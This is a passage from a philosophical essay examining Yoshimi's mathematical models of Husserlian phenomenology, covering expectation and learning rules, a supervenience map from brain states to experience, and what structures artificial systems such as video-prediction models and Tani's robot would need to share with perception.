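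Ramstead, Seth, Hesp and colleagues, in *From Generative Models to Generative Passages* (2022), present this flexibility as an advantage. They suggest that the same kind of model could express claims from various traditions, including claims by Merleau-Ponty, who emphasised the body more than Husserl did. This makes the models useful as a common format, but if rival descriptions of experience all fit it, the fact that Husserl's fits is no evidence that he was right.

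The more specific laws must come from restrictions on the functions. In the 2012 paper, Yoshimi describes a hierarchy of laws about how consciousness must be organised for something of a given type to appear, such as a physical thing, a person or a social institution. The difference between the stain and the after-image suggests a law for physical things, that their trail sets must include looks that shift when the eyes move. Such a law rules out some possibilities, so one could look for exceptions to it.

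Yoshimi also interprets genetic phenomenology as a study of *a priori* rules, which suggests that the learning rule should hold for any possible experience. Amnesia makes that hard to believe. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, would presumably have found the orange hall surprising again an hour later, but he still saw houses as having backs. Perhaps a perceiver has to learn something from one moment to the next to see a house, but that would be a much weaker law than one about lasting knowledge.

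Ordinary perception doesn't always follow the Bayesian version either. When people lift a large box and a small box of the same weight, the small one feels heavier. Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner (2000) had people lift two such objects repeatedly. At first they used too much force on the large one because they expected it to be heavier. After several lifts they had learned to use the right force on both, but the small one still felt heavier. Yoshimi could allow a person to have more than one body of background knowledge, but he would then need a rule for which of them each experience updates.

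### Whether Husserl's expectations are probabilities

In *Anticipation and Habit*, Nikolić (2023) points out that Husserl never discussed probability in detail. She derives a theory of probability from his other concepts, treating it as the "weight" of a possibility. On her account, habit and anticipation give people rough estimates of probability in perception, and explicit reasoning about chances builds on these. If so, a Bayesian rule develops something already in Husserl's descriptions.

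But Husserl gives weights only to some possibilities. In the same lecture series as his lecture on expectation, he describes a figure in a shop window that might be a person or a mannequin. Each possibility has something in its favour, and the viewer wavers between them. He contrasts this with an open possibility, such as the colour of a side of an object that nobody has seen. The viewer expects it to have some colour but has no reason to expect any particular one.

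The orange hall fits the first description well. After one look, the trail set contains both colours, with weights of 0.72 and 0.28, which corresponds to a moment of doubt that a second look resolves. Probabilities suit open possibilities less well. A modeller might give three possible colours a third each, but that also describes someone who knows that a painter chose among the three by rolling a die. A trail set without numbers represents the open case better, but it doesn't distinguish likely trails from unlikely ones, and *The Limit and Its Ground* (2026) warns against treating the horizon as a "bare inventory" of equal possibilities. A modeller therefore needs both probabilities and trail sets without numbers, and a way to tell which possibilities have weights.

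Measuring the weights is also difficult. Since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, philosophers have measured degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Asking the woman at the door to bet on the colour of the walls would make her think about it, so her expectation would no longer be implicit. Yoshimi had already defended Husserl against the philosopher Taylor Carman's related charge that Husserl fills everyday perception with explicit beliefs. In *Husserl's theory of belief and the Heideggerean critique* (2009), Yoshimi answers that Husserl described two systems of belief. One consists of bodily, passive horizons and operates in all experience of objects, while the other operates when people attend to an object's properties. The figure of 0.05 would have to belong to the passive system, but a bet would measure the attentive one.

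### Feeling, value and other people

The book concentrates on seeing physical things. Yoshimi thinks constitutive phenomenology should eventually cover every kind of object. Albarracin and colleagues say their mapping also applies to feelings and relations with others, but they don't work out an example.

Modelling feelings would require more than adding to the list of expected appearances. *The Horizons of Chronic Shame* uses Husserl's concept of the horizon to describe people for whom shame is a "present absence", something they anticipate even when it isn't happening. The learning rule could help explain why such an expectation lasts. Someone who avoids every situation that might expose them never finds out whether they would have been shamed, so nothing frustrates the expectation. But the rule applies equally to someone who expects rain and stays indoors, and it doesn't represent what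 makes the expectation of shame painful.

Adding values can also distort the trail set. Albarracin and colleagues at one point describe it as containing expected perceptions that are consistent with a person's "beliefs, goals and desires". But a patient waiting for a test result may fear bad news and fully expect it. That description would exclude the bad news from the trail set, even though it wouldn't surprise the patient.

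A trail set made up only of looks is too small to describe seeing another person. A mechanical double of the woman's friend could look exactly like the friend from every angle and in every situation. If the woman knew it was a machine, she would expect the same looks from it as from her friend, but she wouldn't see it as someone who can see her. Yoshimi's function would therefore have to include what she takes the friend to be experiencing, which she can't bring into view by moving.

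### The dispute with Lopes

Yoshimi is still working on the formalism, and Yoshimi (2025) announced a talk on mathematical phenomenology that would cover efforts to formalize the horizon. The philosopher Lopes (2023) has criticised his wider programme, which uses neural networks and dynamical systems theory to study consciousness and the brain. Lopes places these tools in the empiricist tradition and contrasts them with Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner language of symbols. Lopes argues that without innate symbols, such systems get all their content from experience. The laws of logic would then seem to be only regularities that people pick up, which leads to the charge of psychologism.

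In a reply listed on PhilArchive, Yoshimi defends a pluralist view, in which symbolic, dynamical and neural-network models each suit particular phenomena and can inform and constrain one another. Lopes answers that choosing among them can't be neutral, because the main point at issue is whether thought consists of symbols. Hubert Dreyfus had made nearly the opposite complaint, that Husserl modelled belief on explicit rules for handling symbols, as early artificial intelligence researchers did.

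Lopes's objection applies less to the 2016 rules than to the neural networks, since *B* could consist of sentences or of connection strengths. When Albarracin and colleagues extend the account to learning mathematics, Husserl's own distinction between a theorem and someone's thinking about it answers the objection. The Bayesian calculation also relies on some logic that the woman doesn't learn by looking at the hall, namely that "orange" and "white" are exclusive alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1.

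## Yoshimi's map from brain states to conscious states

The rules of expectation and learning apply to what a person knows, sees and does, and they leave open what her brain is doing meanwhile. Five years before the book, Yoshimi (2011), in *Phenomenology and connectionism*, had proposed a link to the brain. If the state of a person's brain determines what she is conscious of at that moment, he argues, then limits on how brain activity can unfold lead to limits on how experience can unfold. (Connectionists model the mind with networks of simple units, joined by connections of varying strength.)

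Yoshimi starts from a resemblance between Husserl and the philosopher Paul Churchland, who holds that the mind is the brain. Although they disagree about nearly everything else, both describe a system by its possibilities and treat those possibilities as a space. Husserl considers all the ways a thing could appear, and Churchland considers all the patterns of activity a group of neurons could produce.

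### Brains and experiences as points

Suppose a network has *n* neurons, each with a firing rate between 0 and 1. Its state at any moment is a list of *n* numbers, so its possible states fill a cube with *n* dimensions. For two neurons this is a square, and for the human brain, by Yoshimi's count, it is a cube with 100 billion dimensions. He combines the cubes of all possible brains into one space, *B*. (In the 2011 paper, *B* stands for brain states and *K* for background knowledge.) The cubes leave out the timing of single spikes and the delays along nerve fibres, among other things, but Yoshimi expects his argument to still hold in a more detailed model.

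Brains also change structure as they grow and learn, and a second space, *G*, contains the possible structures. A point *g* in *G* specifies a set of neurons and the strength of every connection between them. Over a lifetime, a person's brain moves slowly through *G*, while its activity moves quickly through the part of *B* that its current structure allows.

The third space, *C*, contains conscious states, each consisting of everything a person is aware of at one moment. Yoshimi's example is his own state as he writes, in which he sees his computer, thinks about the sentence, half hears a conversation and feels some pain in his joints. An itch in his foot would change this state less than skydiving would, so some points of *C* seem to be closer together than others. He doesn't know whether conscious states can be added together, as lists of firing rates can. Zeeman had avoided this question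 in 1964 by identifying *C* with *B* and calling the result a "thought cube".

### Which paths are possible

Yoshimi writes Evol(*S*) for the set of all sequences of states in a space *S*, including those that no system would follow. If *S* is a sheet of paper, Evol(*S*) contains everything someone could draw on it in a given time. A system with four states has 4³ = 64 sequences of three states. If each state has exactly one successor, only four of the 64 can occur, one for each starting state. Yoshimi calls this kind of restriction **dynamical constraint**. A machine with an electrode in every neuron could force a brain through any of the sequences that it wouldn't follow by itself.

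He illustrates the idea with a network of two neurons. Left alone, the network spirals in towards one point in the square of its possible states, wherever it starts. Yoshimi then adds two objects that pass by at regular intervals and stimulate the neurons. The network's state moves away from the resting point as an object comes into view and back towards it as the object leaves, so its paths become loops. If the objects disappeared, the network would spiral to the same point as before. Yoshimi and the mathematician Scott Hotton call this kind of model an **open dynamical system**. It describes the agent both by itself and in its surroundings.

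The loops overlap and cross, which paths in the isolated network never do. A single neuron shows why. Suppose its activity halves at every step, and an object that passes at every second step adds 0.5. Without the object, the activity would fall towards 0, but with it the activity ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. From an activity of 0.5, the neuron goes to 0.75 if the object is passing and to 0.25 if it isn't. The neuron's state alone no longer determines its next state, but the combined state of the neuron and the object does.

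The possible paths of an embedded brain thus depend on its structure and its environment. Yoshimi finds a parallel pair of influences in Husserl. Background knowledge limits which experiences a person can have, and in what order. A toddler can't have the experience of understanding quantum mechanics, for example, and someone who expects white walls can't go on to see an orange hall without surprise. Sensory data, which nobody can alter by wishing, add further limits. In the 1907 lectures, Husserl imagines experience without such rules as a "maelstrom" of sensations, with no physical world in it and "no I and no thou".

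### The derivation in five steps

Yoshimi assumes that conscious states supervene on brain states, which here means that people who differ in their conscious states must also differ in their brain states. The same brain state then always comes with the same conscious state, so a function *f* assigns to a brain state *x* the conscious state *f*(*x*). The function is undefined for brain states in a coma or dreamless sleep, and Yoshimi writes *B′* for the set of brain states where it is defined. He doesn't identify *B* with *C*, because a neuron can presumably fire slightly faster without changing what a person experiences, so several brain states can come with one conscious state. He cites Benjamin Libet's finding from the 1960s that people report no sensation when electrical stimulation of their cortex is below a certain threshold.

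The derivation then runs as follows.

1. A brain structure *g* determines a region of *B′*, the conscious part of what that brain can do.
2. An environment *e* that contains the brain determines which paths through this region can occur.
3. Applying *f* to every state in the region gives the conscious states open to this person.
4. Applying *f* to each possible path, state by state, gives the paths of experience open to her in that environment.
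5. These are a subset of all the conceivable sequences of her conscious states, so the constraint on her brain has led to a constraint on her experience.

Yoshimi considers *f* neutral on the mind–body problem because it only records which states go together. If the mind is the brain, *f* maps every state to itself. If experiences are physical but different brain states can realise the same one, *f* maps many states to one. For a dualist, it maps physical states to non-physical ones. Husserl, an idealist, also considered a version of supervenience. But *f* is neutral only among views that accept supervenience. Descartes thought that mind and body interact through the pineal gland, and Yoshimi points out that if an unstable gland produced different experiences from the same brain state, there would be no *f*.

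*f* is neutral because using it commits us to so little. Bennett (2025) observes in *Supervenience* that philosophers and cognitive scientists often say one thing holds "in virtue of" another, and they don't always mean that one causes the other. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes supervenience from grounding and from dependence. Someone could know every value of *f* and still not know whether the woman sees the house in virtue of what her neurons are doing.

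The assumption is stronger in another respect, since it makes the brain's state at one moment sufficient to determine the conscious state at that moment. Like van Gelder's account of retention, it therefore conflicts with Husserl's view that people can retain only what they have experienced.

Connections between neurons cause a similar difficulty. Yoshimi concedes that different brain structures can have the same cube. Any two brains with the same number of neurons do, however those neurons are connected. If *f* depends only on firing rates, then by step 3 both brains have the same possible conscious states, and a physicist and a person who has never studied physics could differ only in the order of their experiences. Yoshimi could avoid this by counting the connections as part of the brain state, which would move him closer to David Balduzzi and Giulio Tononi, who deny that a firing pattern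 alone determines any experience and look at how it relates to the system's other possible states.

### Four brain states and three experiences

A small example shows how much of the brain's dynamics carries over to experience. Suppose a brain has four states, 1, 2, 3 and 4. State 1 leads to 3, state 2 leads to 4, and states 3 and 4 don't change. Let *f* map states 1 and 2 to the conscious state *p*, state 3 to *q* and state 4 to *r*.

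| Path in the brain | Path in experience |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | *p*, *q*, *q* |
| 2, 4, 4 | *p*, *r*, *r* |
| 3, 3, 3 | *q*, *q*, *q* |
| 4, 4, 4 | *r*, *r*, *r* |

Only four of the 27 conceivable sequences of three experiences can occur, so the constraint carries over as Yoshimi says. But *p* sometimes leads to *q* and sometimes to *r*, although each brain state has only one successor. Similarly, a man might have exactly the same experience of a white wall on two mornings, then think of lunch on one and an unpaid bill on the other, because his brain states differed in a way he wasn't conscious of.

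Experience follows a deterministic rule of its own only if, whenever *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), the states that come after *x* and *y* also have the same value of *f*. Supervenience doesn't guarantee this. In step 4, Yoshimi claims only to derive a set of paths in *C*. These paths need not form a dynamical system, because he defines that as a system in which every initial state has a unique future.

Husserl could object that the example leaves out retention. We can add a state 5 that leads to 1 and a state 6 that leads to 2, with *f*(5) = *s* and *f*(6) = *t*. Then *p* leads to *q* if *s* came before it and to *r* if *t* did. On Husserl's account, a person having *p* still retains *s* or *t*. These are two different total experiences, so a correct *f* would give 1 and 2 different values. Retention therefore restores the rule in this example, but not for the man at the wall if the difference in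 his brain never showed up in anything he experienced.

In some systems even the constraint disappears. Let the brain state be a number *x* from 0 up to but not including 1. The next state is 2*x* without its whole-number part, and *f*(*x*) is *p* below 0.5 and *q* from 0.5 upwards. From 0.625 the brain goes to 0.25 and then to 0.5, so the person experiences *q*, *p*, *q*. This matches the binary digits of 0.625, which are 101, with *q* for 1 and *p* for 0. Any finite string of binary digits begins the expansion of some *x*, so every finite sequence of *p*s and *q*s can occur, even though the brain is completely deterministic. Real brains surely restrict experience, but this is a further fact about *f* and the brain, which step 5 needs.

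Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, agree that supervenience isn't a sufficient account of how mental and neural states are related. They also require mental states to have their own dynamics. They propose grouping brain states so that the present group contains all the available information about which groups will follow, at least as probabilities. Grouping 1 with 2 passes this test if which of them occurs is random, but fails if it depends on earlier experiences.

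Allefeld and colleagues tried this on an 89-minute recording of electrical activity from the scalp of one patient with petit mal epilepsy, in which seizures last a few seconds and leave the patient unresponsive. The program looked for groups of states that the brain seldom leaves. On the raw recording it found three, and during seizures the brain switched rapidly between them. After they removed the fast oscillations and kept only their direction and strength, the program found two groups, which matched normal activity and seizures except for brief relapses. They had expected two states, and they compared the groups with seizures visible in the same recording instead of testing the patient's awareness separately. The distinction was also very coarse. It relied largely on the strength of the oscillations and got much worse without it.

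Moyal, Fekete and Edelman later took a related approach in their Dynamical Emergence Theory, in which the contents of experience correspond to regions of a system's state space that fit its dynamics. Yoshimi leaves *f* open, and either proposal narrows down the candidates for it.

### Faces, meaning, colour and repetition

Nobody can record the firing of every neuron in a brain, so Yoshimi applies his framework to parts of *B* and *C*. The firing rates of visual cortex, for example, form a smaller cube, and he assumes that a smaller version of *f* connects it with visual experience. He admits that the rest of the brain may also have to be active, since a piece of visual cortex in a dish probably has no visual experience.

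Garrison Cottrell trained a network to recognise faces. After training, faces and non-faces produced states in different regions of its state space, and the face region had separate parts for male and female faces and for individuals. If a face area in the temporal lobe works like this, and if *f* keeps the regions apart, people should experience faces in these categories. They do, but this was already known, and most of the prediction comes from the assumption about *f*. A more informative test would change a male face into a female one in small steps, and compare the step at which the network's state enters a different region with the step at which the face begins to look different to people.

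The next application concerns memory, in the kind of network that settles into a stored pattern. While the network settles, its **harmony** rises. In a simple version,

*H* = Σ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activity of unit *i*, *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of its connection to unit *j*, and the sum includes each pair once. For two units with a connection of strength 1, *H* is 1 if both have activity 1, and −1 if one has activity 1 and the other −1. Bruce Mangan links this kind of fit with how meaningful an experience feels, on a scale from confusion to the sense of rightness in a scientific discovery. If *f* preserves harmony, Yoshimi says, researchers could predict the feeling from the neural pattern. However, a person's own front door fits their stored knowledge about as well as anything could, and hardly anyone finds it as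 meaningful as a discovery. A sudden rise in harmony might match the feeling better than its level does.

The most testable application is Churchland's (2009) *Chimerical Colors*, which relies on Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson's opponent-process theory. In this theory, three signals code every colour, one for red against green, one for yellow against blue, and one for light against dark. Staring at one colour tires the cells involved and briefly shifts the code for whatever the person looks at next. Churchland represents this shift as a vector added to the normal code. Suppose black paper normally has the value 0 for yellow against blue and −1 for light against dark, and staring at yellow shifts the first value by −0.5. Black paper will then produce (−0.5, −1), a definite blue that is as dark as black. No ordinary surface could look like that, because any surface that reflects enough blue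 light to look blue reflects too much to look as dark as black. Churchland also predicts oranges more intense than any ordinary orange and greens that seem to glow. Yoshimi invites readers to try the experiment.

Hermann von Helmholtz reported one such effect in the nineteenth century: even pure spectral colours look more intense to someone who has stared at the complementary colour. James Fong and colleagues (2025) produced an unusual colour without fatigue. They aimed laser light at individual receptors in the retina so that it stimulated almost only those for medium wavelengths, whereas ordinary light always stimulates others too. Five people saw a blue-green so intense that they had to dilute it with white to match it to the purest ordinary light. This result supports Churchland's general idea that unusual states of the cells produce unusual colours, but not his account of fatigue.

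A 1983 experiment by Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida is harder for him to accommodate. They kept the border between a red and a green stripe fixed on viewers' retinas, and some viewers reported a reddish green. A signal for red against green can't be positive and negative at once, so the three-signal space has no point for such a colour. Later researchers have disputed whether the viewers saw a new colour or a muddy mixture.

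Churchland wrote *Chimerical colors* in response to critics who said that the parallels between colour experience and neural codes were constructed after the fact. A successful prediction answers that objection. Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, describes Churchland's aim as closing the explanatory gap, and finds his use of the predictions ambiguous. One reason to doubt that they close the gap is that a dualist who accepted the same map from codes to colours would predict the same impossible blue. Success would support the map, as Yoshimi's neutral reading allows, without showing that the codes are identical to the colours.

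Yoshimi's last application draws a conclusion about the brain from a claim about experience. Husserl held that no one can be in the same total conscious state twice, because a person experiences everything against the background of a past that keeps growing. A path in *C* therefore never crosses itself. The brain must also never repeat a state that *f* maps to an experience, since *f* would then give the same experience again. This inference holds whatever *f* turns out to be. Its conclusion is nearly impossible to test, though, and a brain with 100 billion neurons would hardly repeat a state exactly anyway.

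The reverse inference fails, because a brain that never repeats a state could still produce the same experience twice. Yoshimi suggests that since simpler parts of experience recur more easily (the same colour can return to one place in the visual field), simpler parts of brain activity should too. That is plausible for single neurons, but if *f* is many-to-one, the same colour could return without the same firing pattern. Husserl's claim also doesn't fit Yoshimi's remark that *f* might map a whole loop of brain activity to a single conscious state, because a person in that state would have exactly the same total experience for as long as the loop lasted.

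### Tones that sound the same

*f* must assign each brain state exactly one conscious state, which is difficult when people can't tell whether two of their experiences are the same. Suppose a listener can distinguish tones only if they differ by at least 3 hertz. Tones of 440 and 442 hertz sound the same to her, as do 442 and 444, but 440 and 444 sound different. If tones that sound the same always came with the same conscious state, all three tones would come with the same state, and 440 and 444 could not sound different.

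Yoshimi mentions two possibilities. *C* itself might have a semi-order, in which nearby points are indistinguishable but not identical. Or only people's judgements might have this structure, while *C* is exact, like lengths measured with an imprecise ruler. In both cases, some experiences differ in ways the person can't notice. If a neuron fires slightly faster and the person notices nothing, her experience may still have changed, which weakens Yoshimi's reason for thinking that *f* is many-to-one.

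The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a stricter test in 1951, on which two experiences are the same only if they match exactly the same others. By this test, 440 and 442 differ, because 444 matches one and not the other. Sameness is now transitive, so *f* can use it. But tones of 440 and 440.001 hertz also differ, because a tone of 443.0005 is less than 3 hertz from one and more than 3 from the other. Every difference in pitch, however small, now counts as a difference in experience. Goodman's test thus gives *C* the exactness that Husserl said experience lacks. (A real listener's threshold varies from one trial to the next, so a modeller would have to work with probabilities instead of a cutoff at 3.)

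### What the derivation explains before anyone knows *f*

Yoshimi says he knows of no research into what *f* is. He doesn't know whether it is continuous, or whether the brain states that come with consciousness form one connected region. How much the five steps can explain depends partly on what *f* is like. Beer argues in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is by itself too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The derivation adds only supervenience to that idea.

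Yoshimi's five steps also apply to a laptop, where the state of the memory determines the picture on the screen and the program limits how the memory can change. The possible sequences of pictures then follow from the possible sequences of memory states. This is correct, but to predict or explain even one picture, we would need to find out which memory states produce which pictures.

The steps also work with a wrong *f*. In the example with four brain states, suppose *f*(3) is *r* and *f*(4) is *q*. The same derivation now has state 1 leading to the experience *r* instead of *q*, and only someone who knows what the person experienced can tell which version is right. The same problem applies to Husserl's law about the orange hall, that nobody passes from expecting white walls to seeing orange ones without surprise. To explain this law, a neuroscientist would have to show that *f* maps no possible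 brain path to that sequence.

Yoshimi acknowledges that he hasn't reduced phenomenology to neuroscience. A brain's structure might allow different conscious states than the person's background knowledge does. He considers dropping the phenomenological version, since the neural one serves the same purpose and people's reports of their own experience are unreliable. That would be a mistake while *f* is unknown, because researchers can find its values only by comparing brain states with independent descriptions of experience.

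Colour is the clearest example of what a partial *f* could explain. Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, says that vision science can explain why there is a pure yellow but no pure orange. In the opponent-process theory, a colour looks pure yellow when the red-green signal is zero, whereas orange always combines red with yellow. Vision science can also explain why human colours form the lopsided solid in which Albert Munsell arranged them by hue, lightness and intensity. Horst adds that this doesn't close the explanatory gap about how colours feel. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* argues that scientists need only "illuminating connections, not reductions", and that people can accept these connections without being physicalists.

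Even for colour, *f* is incomplete. Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie (1984) recorded from monkey cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. The cells' two colour axes ran roughly from pinkish red to blue-green and from violet to yellowish green, so neither axis ended at pure yellow. Researchers still disagree about whether cells elsewhere in the brain have axes that match the pure hues.

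## What structure an artificial system would need to share

Suppose researchers worked out *f*, Yoshimi's map from brain states to conscious states, for the whole of human colour vision. They still couldn't use it to find out whether a camera sees red, because *f* assigns experiences only to brain states. But the models also describe structures that experience has, and an engineer can check whether an artificial system has them too. Four seem worth checking:

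- a field of qualities in spatial order, like Petitot's colours spread over places;
- the gluing of successive views into one object, with the help of the system's own movement;
- expectations that leave some things open, and that the system revises as it learns;
- paths from state to state that match the paths of experience.

Husserl was describing how things in space appear, not proposing tests for machines, so these structures are at most requirements for perceiving such things. They aren't requirements for consciousness in general, since someone listening to music with their eyes shut is conscious without seeing a coloured surface.

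### Behaviour, computation and physics

A system can have a structure in its behaviour, its computation or its physical workings, and having it in one doesn't guarantee having it in the others. For example, computers normally store a picture as one long list of numbers. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide, the program adds 1 to the position in the list to move one pixel right, and 1,000 to move one pixel down. The computation therefore has a two-dimensional structure, but the memory chip needn't be laid out that way. In V1, neighbouring cells mostly respond to neighbouring places in the visual field, so the structure is physical as well.

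All four structures have versions at each level.

| Structure | In behaviour | In computation | In physical dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of qualities | Pointing to the red patch left of the green one | Treating certain stored values as neighbours | Neighbouring parts respond to neighbouring places |
| Gluing | Recognising a door from a new angle | Mapping places in one view to places in the next | Signals about movement change how the circuits match views |
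| Open expectations | Hesitating at a surprising sight | Giving chances to several next views and updating them | Activity prepares for several inputs, and connections change |
| Paths | Reporting experiences in a certain order | Program states follow one another in a matching order | Voltages or firing rates follow matching paths |

Husserl's descriptions don't determine which column matters, because he bracketed both brains and machines. Gluing and expectation are most naturally treated as computational, since they concern which places a system treats as the same and what it predicts. The choice of level matters more for paths. Husserl describes experience as flowing continuously, while a processor works in steps, several billion a second. But the processor's voltages also change continuously between steps, so the contrast applies only to the computation.

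How close the match has to be also matters. An **isomorphism** pairs the elements of two sets one to one and preserves the relations between them in both directions. That is too strict here, because if Yoshimi is right that several brain states can come with one experience, even a person's own brain isn't isomorphic with their experience. A **homomorphism** also preserves structure, but it can map several elements to one. Suppose the woman walks round the house and sees the front, one side, the back, the other side and the front again. A clock with only an hour hand can match her walk if 12, 4 and 8 o'clock stand for the front, 1, 5 and 9 for the first side, 2, 6 and 10 for the back, and 3, 7 and 11 for the other side. Every hour, the hand moves from a position for one view to a position for the next.

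Merging must have a limit, though. If the woman may also stand still, the front view can follow itself. All twelve clock positions could then stand for the front view, and the map would still preserve "is followed by". By that standard, anything that changes would have the structure of her walk. The map must therefore cover every view and every step from one view to a different one. The clock meets this condition too, but only because four views in a loop are a tiny part of what she experiences.

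### Walls, panoramas and predicted video

A painted wall has colours in spatial order, so it meets the current requirement of a field of qualities. An obvious fix is to require that the system also use this order, which would exclude the wall because nothing in it responds to the blue part being to the left of the orange part. Ordinary image software would still qualify, however, because a program that divides images into regions does respond to such facts.

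Panorama software glues views by matching distinctive points across photographs. It usually infers the camera's movement from the pictures, whereas Husserl held that felt movement comes first. His account is a good reason to strengthen the requirement by making the system use information about movement to decide which places are the same. A phone can meet the stronger requirement with its gyroscope, which records how far the phone has turned even in front of a blank wall.

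If a critic requires the system to move itself, many robot vacuum cleaners qualify. Requiring the system to *feel* its movement might exclude them, but only by assuming an answer to the question that the requirement was supposed to help settle. A modeller can ask for a signal that carries information about movement and has certain effects, but whether anything feels that signal is not a further structural property that the modeller can check.

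Video-prediction models have expectations of a kind, since they calculate what the next frames will look like. Not all of them have *open* expectations. Suppose a white ball on a black table is equally likely to roll to the left or to the right. Engineers often train a model to keep its squared error small. With white as 1 and black as 0, predicting a brightness *a* at the left-hand place gives an average squared error of

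½(1 − *a*)² + ½*a*²,

which is smallest when *a* is ½. The same is true on the right. The best prediction by this measure is two grey balls, which nobody watching the table expects to see. A person's trail set, the set of ways the scene could look without surprising them, contains a white ball on the left and a white ball on the right. A model that generates one of several possible futures each time it runs can represent this, so the requirement does tell some prediction models from others.

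Learning is harder to judge. Engineers usually stop changing a model's connections after training, so an unexpected frame doesn't alter them. But the frame stays in the model's input for a while and affects its later predictions, which is a short-lived version of revised knowledge. A critic can't easily require a lasting change, because people with severe amnesia also fail to keep what they learn and still see houses. Some recent models also respond to movement. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates a scene that a user can steer through, so the next view depends on the direction the user chooses.

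These cases suggest that none of the first three requirements is sufficient. That conclusion depends on the judgement that panorama software experiences nothing, and Prentner (2026), in *Categorical AI phenomenology*, warns against relying on intuitions about which systems are conscious. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another, implies that some simple grids of connected elements would be conscious, which some critics regard as a refutation and some supporters as a discovery. Still, the judgement about panorama software is about as safe as such judgements can be, because the software has almost nothing in common with a perceiver except gluing.

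In a person, the structures also depend on one another, since what the woman expects to see depends on how she is moving. Requiring one set of states to combine gluing, expectation and learning in this way excludes the panorama program, but not the floor-mapping robots that satisfy Yoshimi's rules, since they also join their readings into one map. Either those robots have a little perceptual experience or combining the structures isn't enough to produce it. The requirements may be more useful for ruling systems out. For example, a model that can predict only two grey balls doesn't anticipate things as Husserl said perceivers do.

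### Networks for grasping and recognising

Researchers compared neural networks with phenomenological descriptions well before video models existed. Borrett, Kelly and Kwan (2000), in *Phenomenology, dynamical neural networks and brain function*, started from Merleau-Ponty's discussion of Schneider, a man with a brain injury. With his eyes shut, Schneider could take out a handkerchief and blow his nose, but he couldn't move his arm on command. Merleau-Ponty concluded that grasping and pointing involve two ways of knowing where something is. Pointing involves treating the target as a position in objective space, whereas a person can grasp a familiar cup without doing so.

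Borrett and colleagues modelled grasping with a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself. Two of them had helped train such a network to produce the muscle activity that moves a limb about a single joint. Once started, the network settled into an attractor corresponding to the end of the movement, without comparing the limb's position with a target. Borrett and colleagues connect this with Merleau-Ponty's remark that a grasping movement is "magically at its completion" from the outset.

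Another network learned four sequences of nine images for each of two simple objects. In each sequence, the object moved and turned until it reached a standard view. Given a view that wasn't in any of the sequences, the network could still run through a series of images to the right standard view. Borrett and colleagues say that it anticipated how the object would look next without storing a separate three-dimensional model of it.

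The network's anticipations are narrower than a person's. From any one image it always moves towards the standard view, but someone holding a cup can turn it either way and expects a different view in each case. Its anticipation is therefore more like Petitot's protention, which has a single direction, than a trail set. Borrett and colleagues say they are modelling human experience and not just behaviour, but they call the result "descriptive modeling" and don't attribute experience to the networks.

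They also discuss Dreyfus's objection that a network with no front or back and no preferred way of moving can't acquire human skills without a body like ours. They reply that a modeller who knows enough about the nervous system can build a controller that acts as if it had a human body. That may be enough to describe an experience, but having the experience might still require the body itself.

### A robot that lost its way

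Tani's robot did have a body, though not one like ours. *An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (Tani, 1998) describes a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot travelled clockwise around a closed workspace, and on each circuit it passed two coloured objects and three corners, which served as landmarks. A recurrent network predicted which landmark would come next and how far away it was. After every fifteen landmarks, the robot "slept" while the network trained on the new sequence and on old sequences that it replayed from its own connections.

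The robot relied more on its predictions when they had been accurate and spent longer looking when they hadn't. When its predictions were good, the network, run by itself, cycled through five states that matched the five landmarks, but its activity became chaotic when the predictions failed. Tani found that the robot kept switching between these steady and unsteady phases even when the workspace stayed the same. When he added a corner, the errors rose for several circuits, and after seven more rounds of training the network cycled through six states.

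The unsteady phases came partly from how the robot moved through its surroundings. It couldn't steer while it looked at an object, and poor predictions made it look longer. It then wandered and missed landmarks, which gave the network a misleading sequence to learn from. A simulation of the network without the robot's body and surroundings would have left out part of the cause.

Tani says that the robot's "self-consciousness" arises in the unsteady phases, when its predictions conflict with what it perceives. He compares this with Heidegger's carpenter, who notices himself and the hammer as separate things only when the hammering goes wrong. But the carpenter was already conscious, so the comparison is about a change in what he attends to. In the robot, a failed prediction changes how long the camera looks and how much weight the predictions get. Tani admits that such descriptions may never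 be more than metaphorical. In his best result, the cycle of five states matches five landmarks in the workspace rather than five experiences.

### Deep learning and described experience

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) compare much larger networks with descriptions by Merleau-Ponty and Sartre. In their method, computational phenomenology, a researcher picks out a process in experience, such as recognising which way up a scene is, and compares it with what a network does after training on a similar task. They set aside the question of what consciousness is made of, so the brain plays no part in the comparison.

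One of their examples is a network called RotNet, which learned to identify whether a picture was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It relied heavily on faces and other objects with a usual way up. Merleau-Ponty discusses an experiment in which a person looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees. After some minutes the room looks upright, and Merleau-Ponty thinks that objects, especially faces, anchor the change. Another example is Sartre's point that someone can picture the Pantheon without picturing a definite number of columns. Pictures generated by running an image-recognition network in reverse are often similarly indefinite, and may show one object from several sides at once.

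The similarity in the RotNet example is real, but it has a simple explanation. Most faces in photographs are upright, as are most faces that people meet, so anything that learns from either will find faces a good clue to which way is up. Sharing that clue needn't indicate a shared experience. Beckmann and colleagues also emphasize that neither people nor engineers can break these processes down into readable steps. This is weaker support, because many unrelated processes are hard to read, and researchers have since worked out how parts of some networks operate.

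Beckmann and colleagues offer their comparison as a framework for thinking about networks, without claiming that the networks have experiences. They also note that a network classifying a picture performs its operations in sequence, but that this sequence isn't the temporal course of someone looking around and adjusting what they see as they go. Such a network therefore doesn't meet the standard of matching paths.

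### Islands and loops in Prentner's model

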